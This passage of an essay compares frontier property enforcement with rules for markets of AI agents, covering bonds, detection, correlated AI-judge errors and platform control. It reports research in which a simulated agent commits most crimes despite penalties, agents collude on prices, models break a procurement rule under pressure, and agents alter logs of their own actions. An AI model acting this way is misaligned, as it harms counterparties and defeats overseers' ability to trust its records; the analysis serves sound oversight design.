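In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested penalties on ten agents in a simulated town. All ten ran on Grok, xAI's model, which had been among the most violent in an earlier simulation of the same kind. The agents could work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate and rob one another or set fire to buildings. Intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, which raised its pay. If somebody reported the crime and the evidence held up, the offender lost 210 points.

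In the study that tested penalties most fully, one agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". After a penalty, an agent typically committed another crime within an hour of game time, which meant on its next turn.

However, crime in this town gained more points than it lost on average. Victims and witnesses reported only about one crime in three. Witnesses could prove about half of the reports of intimidation, so the average penalty per act of intimidation was about 34 points, rising to only 69 when a signed record supplied the proof. An agent that cared only about points would have carried on too. Testing whether Anchor could be deterred would have required a penalty of more than about 240 points, even with certain proof. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes under the witness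 system and 11 under the signed record. They may have responded to the risk or to their instructions, which told them that proof was certain.

A penalty is more dependable if it costs a person or company money. The principal can pay afterwards, or somebody can post a bond beforehand, a deposit that the agent's side forfeits if it breaks the agreement. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests bonds made of computing time instead of cash. With either kind of bond, the loss falls on whoever paid for it, and the penalty works only if they care enough to correct the agent.

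### How large a bond has to be

Suppose a breach gains a principal $100 and has a 50% chance of detection. If the principal forfeits a bond of B dollars when caught, cheating yields an average of 100 − 0.5B dollars, which is negative only if B exceeds $200. This assumes that the principal keeps the $100 even when caught. If it must also return the money, any bond above $100 is enough.

When exclusion is delayed, deterring a faster agent from cheating takes a larger bond, because the agent can complete more trades in the meantime. Suppose the agent cheats in every trade until the market excludes it. On average, the second breach is the first that anyone detects. If exclusion is immediate, the agent gains $200 and loses its bond, so the threshold is still $200. If it completes d more trades before exclusion, it gains $100 × (2 + d), and the bond must exceed that amount. The table shows the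 result for an agent that makes one trade a minute.

| Time from detection to exclusion | Further breaches | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $200 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | $1,200 |
| 4 hours | 240 | $24,200 |
| 3 days | 4,320 | $432,200 |

A person who made one such trade a day could commit only three more breaches in three days, so a $500 bond would be enough. Few honest traders could post $432,200 to sell things worth a few hundred dollars each. A marketplace could instead limit how many unsettled trades an agent may have. With a bond just over $1,200, for example, the agent would have to stop after ten trades and wait for them to be checked before making more.

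Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, have built a working version of a bond. A company that provides an agent registers a promise, such as never emailing anyone outside a given list, and deposits a reserve in a smart contract. Software logs the agent's actions and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the log. A user who spots a violation files a claim with a small deposit, and an independent verifier checks the log. If the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the user from the reserve. A provider that fails to produce the log within three days loses the claim.

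In three sets of test tasks, the checks caught a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The share rose to 79.8% after Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and actions more explicitly. If users filed a claim every time, a $100 breach would need a bond above $157 at the lower detection rate and above $125 at the higher one. The checks also had a false-positive rate of about 7%, so honest providers would sometimes have to pay.

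The reserve can run out, too. In Hua and colleagues' example, a provider deposits 1 unit of the cryptocurrency ether and promises 0.1 per violation, enough for ten claims. Later claims wait until the provider adds money. A single fault in an agent with a thousand users could produce a thousand valid claims in an afternoon. Once the reserve is empty, the provider has no money left in it to lose through further violations.

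Even so, users might be better off than under ordinary terms of service. Hua and colleagues report that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Where the cap applies, a customer that pays $50 a month can recover at most $600, even if the agent deletes a database worth far more.

### When the principal gains from the breach

Frontier cheats mostly acted for themselves and lived near the people they cheated. There were exceptions, such as the land agents at Fort Dodge who filed claims for people living elsewhere. An AI agent, by contrast, always acts for somebody, and that person may profit from its misconduct.

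*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that most failures between agents harm the organisations that deploy them, but price collusion usually benefits those organisations. In an example from PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026), a company tells its purchasing agent to find the lowest price, and the agent agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum to pay suppliers. The company saves money until a regulator notices. It may then also have to argue with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement.

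More loyal agents would not help in such a case. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to keep their principals' secrets and resist manipulation by the other side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal while a counterparty presses it for concessions. These qualities are useful in a negotiator, but an agent that has them may still cheat the other side if its principal wants it to.

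A clerk can refuse to help his employer break the law. Some agents also refuse, but Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that many yield to pressure. They set up twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant and told them of an environmental rule that required suppliers to hold a certificate for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for toner cartridges, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Compliance fell sharply when a manager authorised an exception or an employee pleaded a tight budget.

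To deter a breach, the penalty has to exceed what the agent's principal gains from it, which may be much more than the value of the trade. If a breach earns the agent $100 and also wins its principal a customer worth $5,000, a $200 bond is far too small.

### Unequal strength

Umbeck attributed the miners' equal claims to their roughly equal ability to fight. In the earlier example of two miners dividing eight plots, a man who fought more than eight times as well as his rival would get all eight. He would fight for up to an hour over even his last plot, which is worth $1 to him. His rival would need more than eight hours to match that, but would fight for at most eight, because the rival's first plot is worth only $8. Neither man would have a reason to negotiate a code.

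Differences between AI agents can be large. Anthropic secretly ran other versions of its employee market in which each person had an even chance of getting an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 or on a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when a Haiku agent was selling it and for $65, to the same buyer, when an Opus agent was.

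People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs, and of 28 people who had Haiku in one run and Opus in another, 11 preferred what Haiku bought and sold for them. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a smaller disadvantage in simulated consumer markets, where buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more.

None of these sellers broke a promise, so a judge would have nothing to record in his book. A miner facing forty armed men knew that he was outnumbered and could leave. Someone who doesn't know that his agent bargains badly sees no reason to complain, change agents or vote for different rules. A marketplace could give both sides the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four runs, or show each user recent sale prices for similar items. Showing prices would be much cheaper but would help less with unusual goods.

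### Norms that depend on the wording

American miners arrived in California with similar ideas about property, so a newcomer could guess what his neighbours would call theft. If McDowell is right that the geology of surface gold produced the claim system, this shared culture mattered less than it seems. AI agents get their norms from training and instructions. Their training data includes most of what people have written about property and fair dealing, so they know these norms, but a small change in their instructions can change whether they follow them.

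When Okamoto and colleagues told the models that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve complied every time. When the prompt mentioned only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance ranged from 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash. Across the conditions used to compare the models, the most compliant model followed the rule 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%.

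Adding a small fine to the firm wording reduced compliance in seven models. The prompt mentioned a fine of $2,400 and described an audit as unlikely. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell to 48%. The cheaper supplier saved exactly $2,400, so breaking the rule would save money on average unless the company was certain to be caught. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they had come to see it as the price of being late.

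Five models ignored the fine and always complied, so this is not true of all AI agents. But for some models, a bond that is too small could be worse than no bond. In the example above, an agent would learn from a $150 bond that cheating earns $25 on average.

Settlers also had habits of punishment that agents seem to lack. In the public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens out of twenty but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

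A market for agents therefore can't leave as much unstated as a mining camp did. It could phrase its rules as commands and test each model on them before admitting it. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither standard benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply. The market also needs to define its terms. Reid and colleagues warn that two companies' agents may exchange a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" but interpret it differently.

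### The same mistake as buyer, seller and judge

Suppose a British company orders cooling fans for delivery on 03/04/2027, meaning 3 April. Its agent, the seller's agent and the AI arbitrator named in the contract all run on the same model, which reads the date the American way, as 4 March. The fans arrive a month early, and the company's agent accepts them and pays for storage. Even if the company complains, the arbitrator rules that the seller delivered on time, and the seller's record shows a successful trade.

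Reid and colleagues note that companies dealing with one another are likely to rely on the same few AI providers, often without knowing it. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of an agent may make correlated mistakes that do not average out across the economy. They mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when share values fell by about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. Automated trading probably made the fall worse.

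Using a different company's model as the judge helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of questions. If two judges each erred independently in 8% of cases, both would be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. But these three models made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. At that multiple, both judges would be wrong in about 5% of cases, so the second would catch only three of the first one's eight errors in every hundred cases.

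Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the result is 1.4. Stone's appeal panel of five arbitrators would be worth about 1.5 at the same correlation, and no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 1.8. The questions were not contract disputes, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

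The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using a different kind of software might not solve it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised scoring program, although some of these may reflect disagreement among the human raters rather than real mistakes.

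People share mistakes too, but disagreement among Burdue's first jurors saved his life. Twelve copies of one model might well have agreed.

Shared errors undermine arbitration most, but they also undermine smart contracts for complicated work, which *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) expects to need an AI judge to assess quality. Bonds are affected too. If the buyer's agent misses whatever the seller's agent misses, the chance of detection might be 5% instead of 50%, and the bond would have to exceed $2,000. Mixing strong and weak models adds independence. Hossain and colleagues found that eleven mixed judges were worth 3.8 independent ones. However, the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges on one set of questions, and more accurate on another. It may be better to start with simple checks that use no language model, such as counting blank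 cells, and to have people regularly review a random sample of rulings.

### Owners who can switch agents off

A typical AI agent depends on several companies that can stop it at any moment, including the marketplace, the cloud provider and the developer, which can withdraw its model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues could not use the Grok model from the simulation they were recreating, because it had been retired. These companies already govern such agents, so the agents do not have to fill a vacuum with rules of their own.

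In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the ruler cheats. They divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them, which owned Anchor, run the platform. While the host was honest, no crime succeeded. They then programmed it to let its own agents' crimes through, delete them from the log and make false accusations against the other organisations' agents. Over five runs, Anchor committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about these crimes, including 15 from its own agents, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations.

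The victims, the other organisations' agents, did not adapt. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded, and they never proposed expelling the host's agents. Italian merchants, by contrast, took their trade elsewhere when the French king kept arresting them.

The same cheating achieved nothing when each organisation kept its own copy of the record and had to approve the others' actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they were testing, and this result followed from the design. They did not test the system's most obvious weakness, which is that a dishonest organisation can block honest trade by refusing approval, and two that conspire might convict a third.

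In defense of the frontier comparison, settlers also had a distant state and powerful insiders, such as the sheriffs and land officers who led land clubs. This makes the frontier a better guide to the abuse of private power than to life without any government.

Frontier insiders needed many helpers, whose reluctance limited what the leaders could do, as when the crowd at Fort Dodge left Carr alone. A platform owner can close ten thousand accounts with one command, without recruiting anyone to help.

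Other safeguards must take the place of reluctant helpers. Each trader could keep a signed copy of its own dealings so that a host could not quietly erase them, and an outside body could hear appeals against exclusion. Public law may also set limits. In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit left in place its ruling that let Perplexity's assistant shop on Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The court considered only two hacking laws at an early stage of the case, so *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents.

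Some agents have no such ruler, because anyone can run an open model on their own computer and give it a wallet. Reid and colleagues observe that no central party can issue identities to all the agents on the open internet or enforce a shutdown across them. The frontier comparison fits these agents better, but they can change their names far more easily than settlers could.

### What is easier for agents

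Software can stop a forbidden act before it happens, whereas land clubs could pull down a cabin only after somebody had built it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which two parties sign a contract written in formal logic, and a program run by a third party they both trust checks every action an agent requests. The program blocks any action that the agent submits without a proof that the contract allows it. The contract can also delay payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, after which the customer cannot withhold it. The method works even on a malicious agent because it doesn't require anyone to know what the agent wants.

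Hyland-Wood and colleagues got a similar result with simpler rules. Their software refused 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs, and no crime succeeded. Anchor was indifferent to penalties, but this did not matter because it could not commit the crimes.

Evidence is better too. The same researchers found that a signed record proved 92% of reports, while witnesses could prove only 42%. A program can also check every trade for a tiny fraction of its value, so a trader gains much less by leaving the monitoring to others than a land-club member did. If checks catch 95% of breaches and exclusion is immediate, the bond in the earlier example falls from $200 to about $105. The size of the bond depends on how many trades fit between a breach and exclusion, so speed favours whichever side is faster.

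These advantages are greatest where a program can detect the breach. It can refuse a payment above $500 or an email to a stranger, but it can't tell whether a restaurant really opens at nine. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could still mislead one another in permitted messages. Rules with gaps also redirect bad conduct. In one run, the agents started punching after they used up a quota of permitted intimidation.

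Tight limits also make agents less useful. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a security system that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data. An agent completed 77% of a set of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Even complete logs are unreliable if the agent can access them. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which found that agents had altered the recorded results of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The recorder in Johnson County kept the club's book himself, and a market for agents would need to keep its logs where no trader could edit them.
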